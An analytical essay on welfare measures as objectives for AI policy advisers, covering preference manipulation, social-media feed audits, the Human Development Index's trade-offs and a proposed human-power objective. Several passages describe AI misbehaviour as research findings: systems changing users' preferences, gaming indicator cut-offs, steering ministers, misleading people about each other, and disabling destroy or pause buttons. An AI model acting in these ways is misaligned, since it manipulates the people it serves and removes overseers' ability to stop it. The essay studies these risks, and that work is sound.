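In general, each person's weight is 1 divided by the welfare that an extra dollar brings them, so the weights rise with wealth. In the earlier notation, *k* is 10 here, and any value above 4.72 was enough to put the mine first. Someone who denies that a dollar does more for Ana than for Ben can say that the weights are equal, but that also compares Ana's welfare with Ben's.

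The compensation test of Kaldor and Hicks doesn't avoid the comparison, because it requires only that Ben could compensate Ana. If he never pays her, she has lost her home, and anyone who calls the result an improvement is judging that his gain outweighs her loss. Sen concluded that such tests are redundant when the winners pay, since everybody then gains, and unconvincing when they don't.

The test's result can also depend on who starts with what. The example uses a single figure for Ana's loss, but she could pay no more than her income to stay in her home, while she could demand any amount to leave. Suppose she would pay 3,000 dollars a year to stay and would demand 12,000 to leave. The mine then fails the test, because Ben's 10,000 can't cover her demand. But if the company evicts her first and the government later considers closing the mine, she can offer only 3,000 and Ben will want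 10,000, so closing it fails too. Someone therefore has to decide whether Ana has a right to the land before running the test.

Hicks hoped that gains and losses would even out over many projects, leaving nearly everyone ahead. That is more plausible when officials choose projects for various reasons than when one system chooses them all by the same calculation. Ana's 3,000 dollars is 30 percent of her income. If a resident with Ben's income would give up the same share to stay, the loss would count as 30,000 dollars and the mine would be rejected. A system that searched thousands of sites for the highest total would therefore tend to put mines where people are poor.

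### The case for trusting choices

Economists have good reasons to prefer choices to statements. Ana gives up nothing by saying in a survey that the clinic is worth 5,000 dollars a year to her, but spending that much on health care would take half her income. Choices also leave records that an auditor can check.

Relying on choices also protects people from paternalism. An adviser that is allowed to dismiss choices as mistakes can dismiss any choice its operator dislikes. If Ana spends her savings on her sister's wedding instead of dental work, an official who has never met her is poorly placed to say she chose wrongly. Khambatta and colleagues' method avoids some of this danger because it uses each person's own ideals, but somebody still has to decide that those ideals should take priority over the person's choices.

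These arguments are strongest for goods like bread, which people buy often and can judge soon afterwards, and policies are rarely like that. Ana doesn't buy clinics or evictions, so the adviser has to infer her figures from something like house prices, or ask her. Asking gives up the main advantages of observing real choices, and Ana has a reason to exaggerate once she knows her answer will affect the decision. Clicks are real choices, but they take so little effort that automated accounts can fake them by the thousand.

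### When the system can change what people choose

An AI system that learns from choices may also influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which the system's actions can change the user's state of mind, *θ*, and with it the reward *R* that the user would assign to each action *a*. A designer could score actions by the user's preferences at the time,

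total = sum over *t* of *R*(*aₜ*; *θₜ*),

or by the preferences the user had at the start,

total = sum over *t* of *R*(*aₜ*; *θ*₀).

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. After the third, the total is +100. A system that scores each action by the preferences he has at the time, and plans more than two steps ahead, will therefore always convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximize long-run engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

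Scoring by this user's initial preferences would protect him, but the system would show conspiracy theories forever to a user who started as a believer. A therapy chatbot with the same objective could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that a patient endorsed at the first session, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that in many settings it does nothing. Making the system plan less far ahead removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. We also can't tell from the scores alone which influence is bad. The same scores could describe a good education if we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves.

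A policy adviser could change people's choices without persuading anyone. The mine would score higher if Ana put a lower value on staying, and she would if the council stopped repairing her street. If the adviser had recommended stopping the repairs, Ana's choice to leave for little money would be real and consistent, but the recommendation would have produced it. Ruan (2026) observes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

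### What feeds do with engagement

Social media feeds already optimize for people's choices on a large scale. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's feed in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the tweets presented in random order.

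Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so by revealed preference it was an improvement. But users' stated preference for the algorithm's tweets over the recent ones was only 0.06 standard deviations, and among political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17).

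Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about twenty per user, by whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting top ten was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore create an echo chamber. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided the extra exposure to the user's own side, but the researchers, rather than the users, decided that hostility should count against a tweet.

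The re-ranking is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets. With more to choose from, users might have wanted civil posts from their opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied broader values on the same platform after it became X. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 715 American users about 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and collected their feeds with a browser extension. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed. They could then correlate each user's ranking of the values with the values in the posts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

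Users mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, however, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that expressed values the user ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. Party made a difference, and so did the kind of engagement:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
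| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the algorithm's figure for Republicans was slightly positive, while the one for Democrats remained negative.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the pattern. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement they recorded, but the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. People often reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm may then show them more such posts. Nobody has yet tested this explanation causally, and the data on individual engagement come from just 149 participants.

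If the explanation is right, people's choices are only part of the problem. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, and a feed that relied on them might have matched those values too. The platform's engineers decided how much a reply should count, so they partly constructed the "preference" the feed optimized. The negative correlation describes only which posts the algorithm promotes from accounts people follow, so what users see from those accounts may still lean towards their values. The researchers have built a tool that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, but in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, Epstein warns that it could do little more than echo personal tastes.

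*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested whether the algorithm changes what people later choose, which neither audit did. The experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Afterwards, 11.7 percent of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

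Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it, partly because they kept following accounts they had found through it. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't measurably change in either group. The effects were modest, but the algorithm had changed some of the evidence it would later use, because a feed draws on the accounts people follow. The algorithm may also have affected the audits, which compare its selections with posts from followed accounts. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that it may have influenced whom their participants followed.

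It is less clear whether companies are deliberately using chatbots to reshape what customers want. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds little direct evidence of it so far, but cites several experiments in which biased language models shifted people's opinions.

### Are preferences the right foundation?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers shouldn't treat preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a record of choices omits the reasons. Ana may prefer the clinic to the road because her sister is ill. An adviser that knows only her ranking won't realize that it may change when her sister recovers.

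People may also hold values that they can't measure against each other. Ana might have no rate at which she would trade her home for money, yet a survey that requires an answer will still record a figure such as 3,000 dollars. Expected utility theory doesn't solve this problem, because it requires preferences to be coherent but doesn't specify which ones are acceptable, so even a sadist's preferences can meet its requirements.

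Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by the people it affects. The standards for a policy adviser might resemble those for a good civil servant. The adviser would have to tell the minister that the mine evicts Ana, however large the total, and it couldn't make her street worse so that she would be easier to move. These standards seem to describe what a government should want from an adviser better than a single score does.

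Standards of conduct still don't rank the clinic against the road, and Ben can hold out longer than Ana in any negotiation over those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for principles that people with different interests could all accept. But finding out whether Ana and Ben accept a principle would require asking them or watching what they do, which again relies on stated or revealed preferences.

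## Capabilities and social indicators

If Ana has had little for so long that she no longer wants much, her answers and her choices can both mislead an adviser. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances. Amartya Sen made them a central reason for judging lives by what people are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are or what they would pay.

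One of Sen's examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 percent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The widows may really have been healthier, which the survey can't rule out. Sen's later comparison of Indian states is stronger evidence that reported illness can mislead, because the reports can be checked against death rates. People in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar died much younger and reported the least. Sen argued that people with more schooling and more doctors nearby recognise more of their illnesses. An adviser that placed clinics where people reported the most illness would have put them in Kerala.

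Sen didn't want to use income either, because people need different amounts of it to do the same things. If Ana used a wheelchair, she might have to spend more than Ben to get to work. He therefore proposed looking at people's functionings and capabilities. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may have the same functioning, since neither is eating, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to eat.

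### Which capabilities count

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. In her theory, governments owe every citizen a minimum level of all ten, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. She counts adequate shelter as part of bodily health. An adviser using the list would therefore object strongly to the mine, however much Ben earned from it, if the eviction left Ana without adequate shelter.

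Sen refused to give a fixed list of capabilities. He accepted lists drawn up for a particular purpose, but he thought a society should decide what belongs on them through public discussion rather than have a theorist decide in advance.

A fixed list is harder for an AI adviser to tamper with, but its designers must decide how much health or shelter counts as enough. The list also doesn't rank the clinic against the road if Ana and Ben are above every minimum, or show whom to help first when money is short. Sen's approach lets people correct a bad list through public discussion, but if the adviser writes the briefings for that discussion, it can influence which capabilities end up on the list.

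### Could she have done otherwise?

Statistics mostly record functionings. A labour survey shows that a woman has no job, but seldom whether she could have had one. Researchers can ask her, but if she has never thought of working, she may say that nothing stops her. They can also compare groups. If almost no women work in one district and most do in the next, something other than preference probably explains the difference, but the comparison doesn't show which of the women without jobs would rather have one.

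The gap between what people achieve and what they are free to achieve is small for some indicators. Few people who could live to 80 choose to die at 50, so life expectancy is decent evidence of the capability to live long. The gap is larger for employment, worship or having children, because people who are free to choose make different choices about them.

A system scored on achievements can also raise them by coercing people. If the target is the share of people who had a medical check-up this year, forcing someone to attend counts as much as opening a clinic that they can use when they like. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is meant to avoid this by calculating people's options directly, but official statistics include no similar measure.

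### The price of a year of life

The best-known index based on Sen's ideas is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched in 1990. Sen doubted that one number could describe so much. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, who founded the project, persuaded him that an index had to be as crude as national income to compete with it.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the formula. Each country gets a score for health, education and income, and the index is the cube root of their product:

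HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

With life expectancy *L* and yearly income per person *Y*, in dollars adjusted for local prices, two of the scores are

health = (*L* − 20) / (85 − 20)

income = ln(*Y*/100) / ln(75,000/100).

The education score in UNDP's Human Development Index is the average of the years of school a child can expect, divided by 18, and the years the average adult completed, divided by 15. UNDP describes each of the index's dimension scores as a proxy for capabilities, and assumes that capabilities grow with the logarithm of income.

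The formula implies an exchange rate between income and life. Because the index multiplies the scores, a 1 percent rise in any of them has the same effect. An extra year of life expectancy raises the health score by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20) of itself, and an extra dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1/(*Y* · ln(*Y*/100)). For small changes, one year of life expectancy is therefore worth

*Y* · ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

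dollars of yearly income per person. The upper limits of 85 years and 75,000 dollars cancel out. The table applies the formula to two round-number cases, to UNDP's worked example of Benin, and to two countries from UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025).

| | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of one year, in dollars | As a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 1,000 | 60 | 58 | 5.8% |
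| Benin | 3,806 | 60.8 | 340 | 8.9% |
| Costa Rica | 23,417 | 80.8 | 2,100 | 9.0% |
| Rich country | 50,000 | 80 | 5,200 | 10.4% |
| Kuwait | 56,612 | 80.4 | 5,900 | 10.5% |

People in Costa Rica and Kuwait live about equally long, but in the index an extra year of life is worth almost three times as many dollars in Kuwait. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a dollar buys more of what matters in a poorer country. But even as a share of income, an extra year is worth nearly twice as much in the rich country in the table as in the poor one.

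These values also depend on the lower limit of 20 years. UNDP chose it because no country in the twentieth century had a lower life expectancy, so it doesn't reflect a judgment about the value of life. With a limit of 30, the year in the poor country would be worth 77 dollars instead of 58. Income above 75,000 dollars adds nothing to the score, so a system maximizing the index would give up all income above that level for one more day of life expectancy.

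### Ana and Ben inside the index

The formula has no terms for individuals, but using it still means weighing them against each other. UNDP enters national averages, so a dollar has the same effect whether Ana or Ben receives it, as in the Treasury's unweighted figures. The mine raises their average income from 55,000 to 60,000 dollars. Ana's eviction doesn't change any of the scores, and neither does the road if it only saves Ben time. If both have a life expectancy of 80, the clinic scores higher than the mine only if it adds more than about 1.7 years to Ana's life.

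UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted index, which multiplies each score by a measure of how evenly people share the good being scored. For income, that measure is the geometric mean divided by the ordinary mean. With two people, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their incomes, so Ana and Ben start at about 31,600/55,000, or 0.57. In UNDP's example of Nepal, the adjustment lowers the index from 0.622 to 0.437.

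This version counts the mine as a loss even without the eviction. Ben's extra 10,000 dollars raise the income score from 0.953 to 0.966 but lower the equality factor from 0.575 to 0.553, so the product falls from 0.548 to 0.534. At their average income, the adjusted score falls when anyone who earns more than about 1.2 times the average gains money. If Ben's income fell to Ana's 10,000 dollars and she gained nothing, the score would rise to 0.70, so a system that maximized the index would have a reason to cut his income. The flaw does little harm in UNDP's own use of the index, which is to show how unequally countries share their achievements.

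### Ravallion's objection

Before 2010, UNDP averaged the three scores by adding them. That year it switched to multiplying them to stop countries from making up for poor health with high income at a constant rate. Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, argued in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula had greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users wouldn't notice.

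If UNDP still added the scores in its Human Development Index, a year of life expectancy would be worth about 10 percent of income everywhere under the current limits, or 102 dollars at an income of 1,000 and 5,090 at 50,000. Multiplying the scores, as UNDP now does, lowers the value to 58 dollars in the poor country and raises it slightly in the rich one. In the poor country, income growth of about 6 percent is therefore enough to offset the loss of a year of life expectancy in the index.

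Ravallion also found that the index's weights imply a value for extra schooling many times its economic return. In Benin, they make one more year of schooling for the average adult worth about 1,170 dollars per person, or 31 percent of income, while economists commonly estimate that a year of school raises earnings by about 10 percent. A system that maximized the index in Benin would accept a three-year fall in life expectancy in exchange for that extra year of schooling. Few people would make that trade, even though schooling has value beyond wages.

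Francisco Rodríguez, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied that such trade-offs weren't relevant to the index and that even calculating them in money was incorrect. His position is understandable, since an index of capabilities isn't meant to measure what people would pay. But as Ravallion (2010) pointed out in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez also criticised the old formula for assuming constant trade-offs, a criticism that makes sense only if trade-offs matter.

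In a later reply, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) raised a more serious problem with Ravallion's alternative, a family of indices proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. He agreed that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traced each problem to a particular assumption and showed how to build an index that avoids both problems.

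Sensible rankings may be enough if the index is only used for a yearly league table. But an adviser that uses it to choose policies also acts on its trade-offs between income and life expectancy. In the poor country, such an adviser would cancel a health programme that added a year to life expectancy if the same money could raise yearly income by 65 dollars a head. Ministers don't follow the index so literally, though *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) notes that UNDP documents many examples of the index influencing policymakers.

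### Just over the line

Many social indicators record how many people, or which countries, are above a cut-off. The cut-off for UNDP's "high human development" category is a score of 0.700 on its Human Development Index. Makhana Mornings' *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) reports that India's score rose from 0.699 in 2024 to 0.700 in 2025, which put it in the category for the first time, while its rank stayed at 127th of 193. There is no sign that anyone gamed the figure, and India's life expectancy had risen by more than three years in a decade. But less than three extra months of life expectancy would raise India's score by 0.001. An AI system rewarded for a country's category would gain from those months only when they moved the country across a cut-off.

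Poverty lines create the same incentive among individuals. Suppose the line is 1,000 dollars a year, 100 people live on 950 and another 100 on 500, and an adviser has 5,000 dollars to give away.

| Use of the money | People below the line | Average shortfall | Average squared shortfall, as a fraction of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 275 dollars | 0.126 |
| 50 dollars to each person on 950 | **100** | 250 dollars | 0.125 |
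| 50 dollars to each person on 500 | 200 | 250 dollars | **0.103** |

An adviser told to minimise the number of poor people would give all the money to the poor people who need it least. Even without a budget, it could lower the number by taking 50 dollars from each of the poorest and giving the money to people closer to the poverty line. Sen criticised headcounts for this in 1976. Economists have since proposed measures such as the squared shortfall in the last column, which reverses the choice because it gives a dollar ten times as much weight for someone on 500 as for someone on 950. Cubing the shortfall instead would give a hundred times as much weight, so replacing the cut-off means choosing how much more the poorest should count.

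People respond to cut-offs in the same way. After 2002, American federal law judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency mark. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found in *Left Behind by Design* (2010) that test scores in Chicago rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, who were unlikely to reach the mark even with extra teaching.

### The UN's 31 indicators

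Governments can avoid the HDI's exchange rates by publishing indicators side by side, in what statisticians call a dashboard. In May 2026, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed one to complement gross domestic product (GDP). The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) lists 31 indicators, close to half of them taken from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals:

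| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Disposable income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent, poverty headcount, women's pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital, trust in other people, environmental assets |

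The group left out causes of progress, such as research and innovation, so that the dashboard would show only outcomes. It also warned that some abuses, including torture and forced disappearances, "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics" and need legal and institutional safeguards as well.

Several of the indicators have cut-offs. One counts the rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road. A planning system scored on it would gain from rerouting a road to bring a village from 2.1 kilometres away to 1.9, but would gain nothing from bringing a road closer to a village 20 kilometres away unless the road came within two kilometres. The poverty headcount has a partial safeguard, because the group fixes the poverty line at a baseline. The World Bank's line moves with median income, so without the fixed baseline a system could reduce measured poverty by making the typical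 household poorer.

Several of the indicators also lag by two to four years, so officials have little chance to notice that an AI system is gaming them before the damage spreads.

The group acknowledges that when one indicator improves and another worsens, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall. It therefore recommends developing a few headline indices, but its members couldn't agree on any. They offer two illustrations. One adjusts household income up or down according to how a country's inequality compares with a fixed reference level. The other starts with that adjusted income and reduces it when health, environmental quality or something else falls short of a benchmark.

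The group describes the drawbacks of each way of choosing weights. Statistical methods that derive weights from patterns in the data leave the value judgements implicit. Equal weights, as in the HDI, are transparent but "essentially arbitrary". Experts or public consultations can set the weights, but the result depends on how the organisers frame the questions and whom they consult. The second illustrative index would use people's preferences, which researchers could estimate from choices, stated preferences or life-satisfaction surveys, but this brings back the difficulties of each method.

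### A dashboard cannot choose a policy

An adviser that must recommend one programme needs more than a dashboard. It can safely prefer a programme that does at least as well as every other on all 31 indicators and better on some, but there will rarely be one. If each indicator were an independent coin toss between two programmes, the chance that one led on all 31 would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to move together, which improves the odds, but one small exception is enough to prevent either programme from leading on all of them. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces a Nature Relationship Index, on which countries with low human development average 0.62 and those with very high human development average 0.61. The second group is by definition far ahead on the HDI, but the 0.01 difference means it doesn't lead on both indices.

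The clinic would raise healthy life expectancy. The mine would raise disposable income, use up environmental assets and slightly increase income inequality. Comparing the indicators one by one does not rank either project above the other, and none of the 31 indicators directly records that Ana was forced out of her home. If the government still expects a recommendation, the system must weight the indicators, even if no designer has set the weights.

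A more cautious design would have the adviser present every programme that no other programme beats on all counts, and let a minister choose. The minister would then weigh the indicators openly, for a particular case, which seems better than relying on a formula that nobody has examined. This works for three programmes. If the system drafts ten million variants, most of them will remain on the list, and any rule the system uses to cut it to five already contains weights. A system whose objective favoured the mine could steer the minister towards it by listing it beside four clinics that cost too much.

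A published index is easier to challenge than a language model's recommendation. Ravallion could calculate the value the HDI placed on a year of life because UNDP publishes the formula. If a language model read all 31 indicators and recommended the mine, auditors would have to infer how it weighted them by asking it to rank hundreds of invented programmes, and they might get different weights when they changed the wording.

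## Human power as a measured objective for AI

Official statistics mostly record what Ana does, but an AI system with a good model of the world could try to compute what she was able to do, by predicting what would happen if she looked for work or pursued any other goal. Heitzig and Potham propose calculating human power from such predictions and making that power the system's only objective.

The idea has a history in robotics. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's "empowerment" as the most information its actions can carry about the later state of the world. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because choosing one of eight takes three yes-or-no decisions. Later researchers used the measure for assistants that increase a person's empowerment instead of their own. Empowerment is hard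 to compute, so a team led by Yuqing Du substituted the spread of end states that random actions would reach, and a team led by Vivek Myers trained neural networks to approximate it. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure doesn't account for people's mistakes and has no clear connection to reaching goals.

### From one goal to everybody's power

In the August 2026 version of the proposal, a goal is a set of situations in which a person would have what she wanted. For each possible goal, the system predicts how the person would act if she were pursuing it, including her likely mistakes, and calculates her chance of success. It then discounts that chance for delay. If she has an 80 percent chance of seeing a doctor two steps from now, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, her capability *C* for that goal is 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65. A goal she has already reached scores 1,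 and one she can't reach scores 0.

Her individual power *I* combines these scores across all possible goals:

*I* = log₂ of the sum of *C^ζ*.

The exponent *ζ* must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose Ana can choose between two jobs and is certain to get the one she picks. Leaving aside delay and the goals she has already reached, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, so she has one bit of power. Now suppose she must choose between two employment agencies, and each tosses a coin to place her in one of two jobs. Heitzig and Potham count this as four goals, each of which she can reach with probability 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has zero bits, the same as if she had no choice.

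With an exponent of 1, both cases would score one bit. Klyubin's measure also gives one bit for both, because in each case Ana makes one choice with distinguishable results. The higher exponent therefore builds in a preference for reliability. That preference seems sensible for medical care, but someone who would rather have a chance at four careers than a guarantee of two would not share it.

The next step combines individuals into aggregate power *P*:

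*P* = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−*ξI*).

The parameter *ξ* sets how strongly the system favours people with little power. When *ξ* is 1, each person's term is simply 1 divided by the effective number of goals they can reach, and a smaller total means more aggregate power. Suppose that Ana can reach 8 goals and Ben 64, and that the three programmes change these invented numbers as follows:

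| | Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Sum of the terms | *P*, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 8 | 64 | 0.141 | 2.83 |
| Clinic | 10 | 64 | 0.116 | **3.11** |
| Road | 8 | 80 | 0.138 | 2.86 |
| Mine | 4 | 128 | 0.258 | 1.96 |

The clinic ranks first and the mine ranks last. Raising Ana from eight goals to nine would count as much as raising Ben from 64 to 576.

Finally, the system looks ahead. It adds up disempowerment over future moments, giving less weight to later ones, and averages over the ways events could turn out:

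*L* = −log₂ E[(sum over *t* of *γᵗ* · 2^(−*ηPₜ*))^*ρ*].

Here *γ* discounts later moments, *η* penalizes sacrificing power at one time for power at another, and *ρ* penalizes uncertainty. The system then chooses actions at random, favoring those that lead to higher *L*. Each additional bit makes an action 2^*β* times as likely, which is 32 times when *β* = 5. Heitzig and Potham keep *β* finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and full maximization could drive those to terrible levels.

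### A person's last choice

When *ξ* is 1, no gain to Ben can justify taking away Ana's last binary choice if he already has at least one bit. Suppose each of them has one bit. Their terms are 1/2 each, for a total of 1. If Ana loses her choice, her term rises to 1, and Ben's stays above zero however powerful he becomes. The total is then more than 1, which means aggregate power has fallen.

This protection doesn't hold against gains to several people. If Ana loses her last choice so that two others can go from two options to eight, the total falls from 1.5 to 1.25, and the system counts that as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to up to 2^*ξ* − 1 people who start with one bit each. To cover a million people, *ξ* would have to be about 20. Someone with one bit less power than everyone else would then count about as much as a million of them,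 so the rule would come close to maximin.

The mine leaves Ana with four goals, so the protection doesn't apply to her eviction. With *ξ* at 1, the system would recommend the mine over doing nothing if the mine benefited 17 people as much as it benefits Ben.

### Whether probabilities avoid comparing people

Heitzig and Potham write that because *C* has a natural range from 0 to 1, it avoids the arbitrary units of utility functions and domination by utility monsters. They are largely right about the monsters. As Ben becomes able to reach more goals, his term only shrinks towards zero. The 2026 version also requires every possible situation to fulfil at least one goal, so nobody can have less than zero bits and no term can exceed 1. An extremely powerless person therefore can't dominate the sum either.

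The list of goals reintroduces arbitrary units. A 50 percent chance is the same probability for Ana and Ben, but a 50 percent chance of a kidney transplant adds 0.25 to the sum, and so does a 50 percent chance of a parking space. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires this equal treatment of goals, which makes the result depend on how finely somebody divides them.

Suppose Ana's original eight goals all concern the land around her home, and Ben can't reach any of them. If the designers split each into ten, perhaps by crop, she has 80 goals. The clinic still adds two, and the road still takes Ben from 64 to 80. The sum of the terms is now 0.028 with the clinic and 0.025 with the road, so the road wins, even though neither person's life has changed. This is very similar to multiplying one person's utility numbers by ten, and nothing Ana or Ben chooses could show which list is correct.

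In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such differences can distort the measure and that people could exploit them. They suggest treating every state in the system's model of the world as a possible goal instead. That removes the separate list, but the result depends on the model's level of detail. If the model has a thousand states for Ben's office and ten for Ana's field, Ben will tend to count as more powerful. They also hope to derive the goals from what large language models have learned about people in general, which could favour goals that people often write about.

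Another problem is that adding a person can lower *P*. If two people have one bit each, *P* is zero. Adding a third person with three bits lowers it to −0.17, even though the newcomer is better off than the other two and takes nothing from them. The formula assumes a fixed population. If designers let the population change, a system that maximized *P* would have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties of this kind in very large settings and don't resolve them.

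So the proposal replaces comparisons of welfare with comparisons of options. This has some value, because anyone can read the formula and work out what it assumes about Ana's ninth goal, as Ravallion worked out the price that the Human Development Index implicitly puts on a year of life. But to check a recommendation, an auditor would also need the list of goals and the system's predictions of how people would pursue each one.

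### What the objective would encourage

Heitzig and Potham work out how a system with this objective would behave in simple situations. In one, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and is fairly patient. If the system obeys immediately, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Asking her once to confirm raises it to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly, so the system asks once. Such a system would also tend to make binding promises about its behaviour, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond.

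The objective also leads the system to avoid overwhelming people with options, but its menus are still long. Suppose someone picks the option she wants 80 percent of the time from a menu of six. With *ζ* = 2, the score is highest with a menu of about 19, from which she would pick the right option only 53 percent of the time. The longer menu scores higher because the added options outweigh the drop in reliability. A larger exponent would shorten the menu, but someone would have to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

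More worryingly, the system would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not always. In one numerical example, the system's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 units, and it disables the pause button if it expects her to press it more often than about once in eleven steps. If its help raised her power from 50 to 100, the same formula would put the limit at about once in a hundred steps. The system would therefore become harder to pause as people came to depend on it more, which is when a fault would do the most damage.

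The system could also have a reason to mislead people about each other. An example in the 2025 version works as follows if we suppose that Ana and Ben fish the same lake. Each can hold back or take as much as possible:

| | Ana's chance of reaching her goal | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Only Ana holds back | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only Ben holds back | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both take as much as possible | 1/6 | 1/6 |

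Ana does best by taking as much as she can if she expects Ben to hold back, and by holding back if she expects him to take as much as he can. If their expectations are accurate, one of them ends up with a 1/3 chance and the other with certainty. The system gets a better score by convincing each that the other will take as much as possible, so that both hold back. The outcome is arguably fairer, but it depends on two false beliefs, and an adviser to a whole society would have many opportunities to create such beliefs.

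A research system might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example if only it could understand most of its discoveries. It might also withhold dangerous things from people who want them. In a 2025 calculation, the system would give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma only if her chance of taking it at each step was below one in a million. Few people would object to that, but similar reasoning could discourage it from helping someone raise a child or take religious vows, since both close off other goals for years.

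Heitzig and Potham doubt that all these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase aggregate human power as the system measures it. That defence assumes the measure is right, which is the point in dispute. They also suggest penalizing the system for creating false expectations, or making it plan as though it might break down or become corrupted, so that people would rely on it less.

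An AI system that scores itself by how well Ana's preferences are satisfied can gain by changing what she wants. Heitzig and Potham's measure removes this common incentive to manipulate people, because their actual wants don't enter the score. For the same reason, the score doesn't protect those wants. If an adviser talked Ana out of caring about her home, she would be exactly as powerful as before on this measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) develops a definition of empowerment for studying real conversations with chatbots, and centres it on a person's own values. By that definition, an AI system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user.

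### What experiments have shown

Heitzig and Potham have published one experiment, in the 2025 version. A simulated robot and one simulated human shared a small grid, where a locked door separated the human from a green square. The human wanted to reach the square, but the robot didn't know this and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

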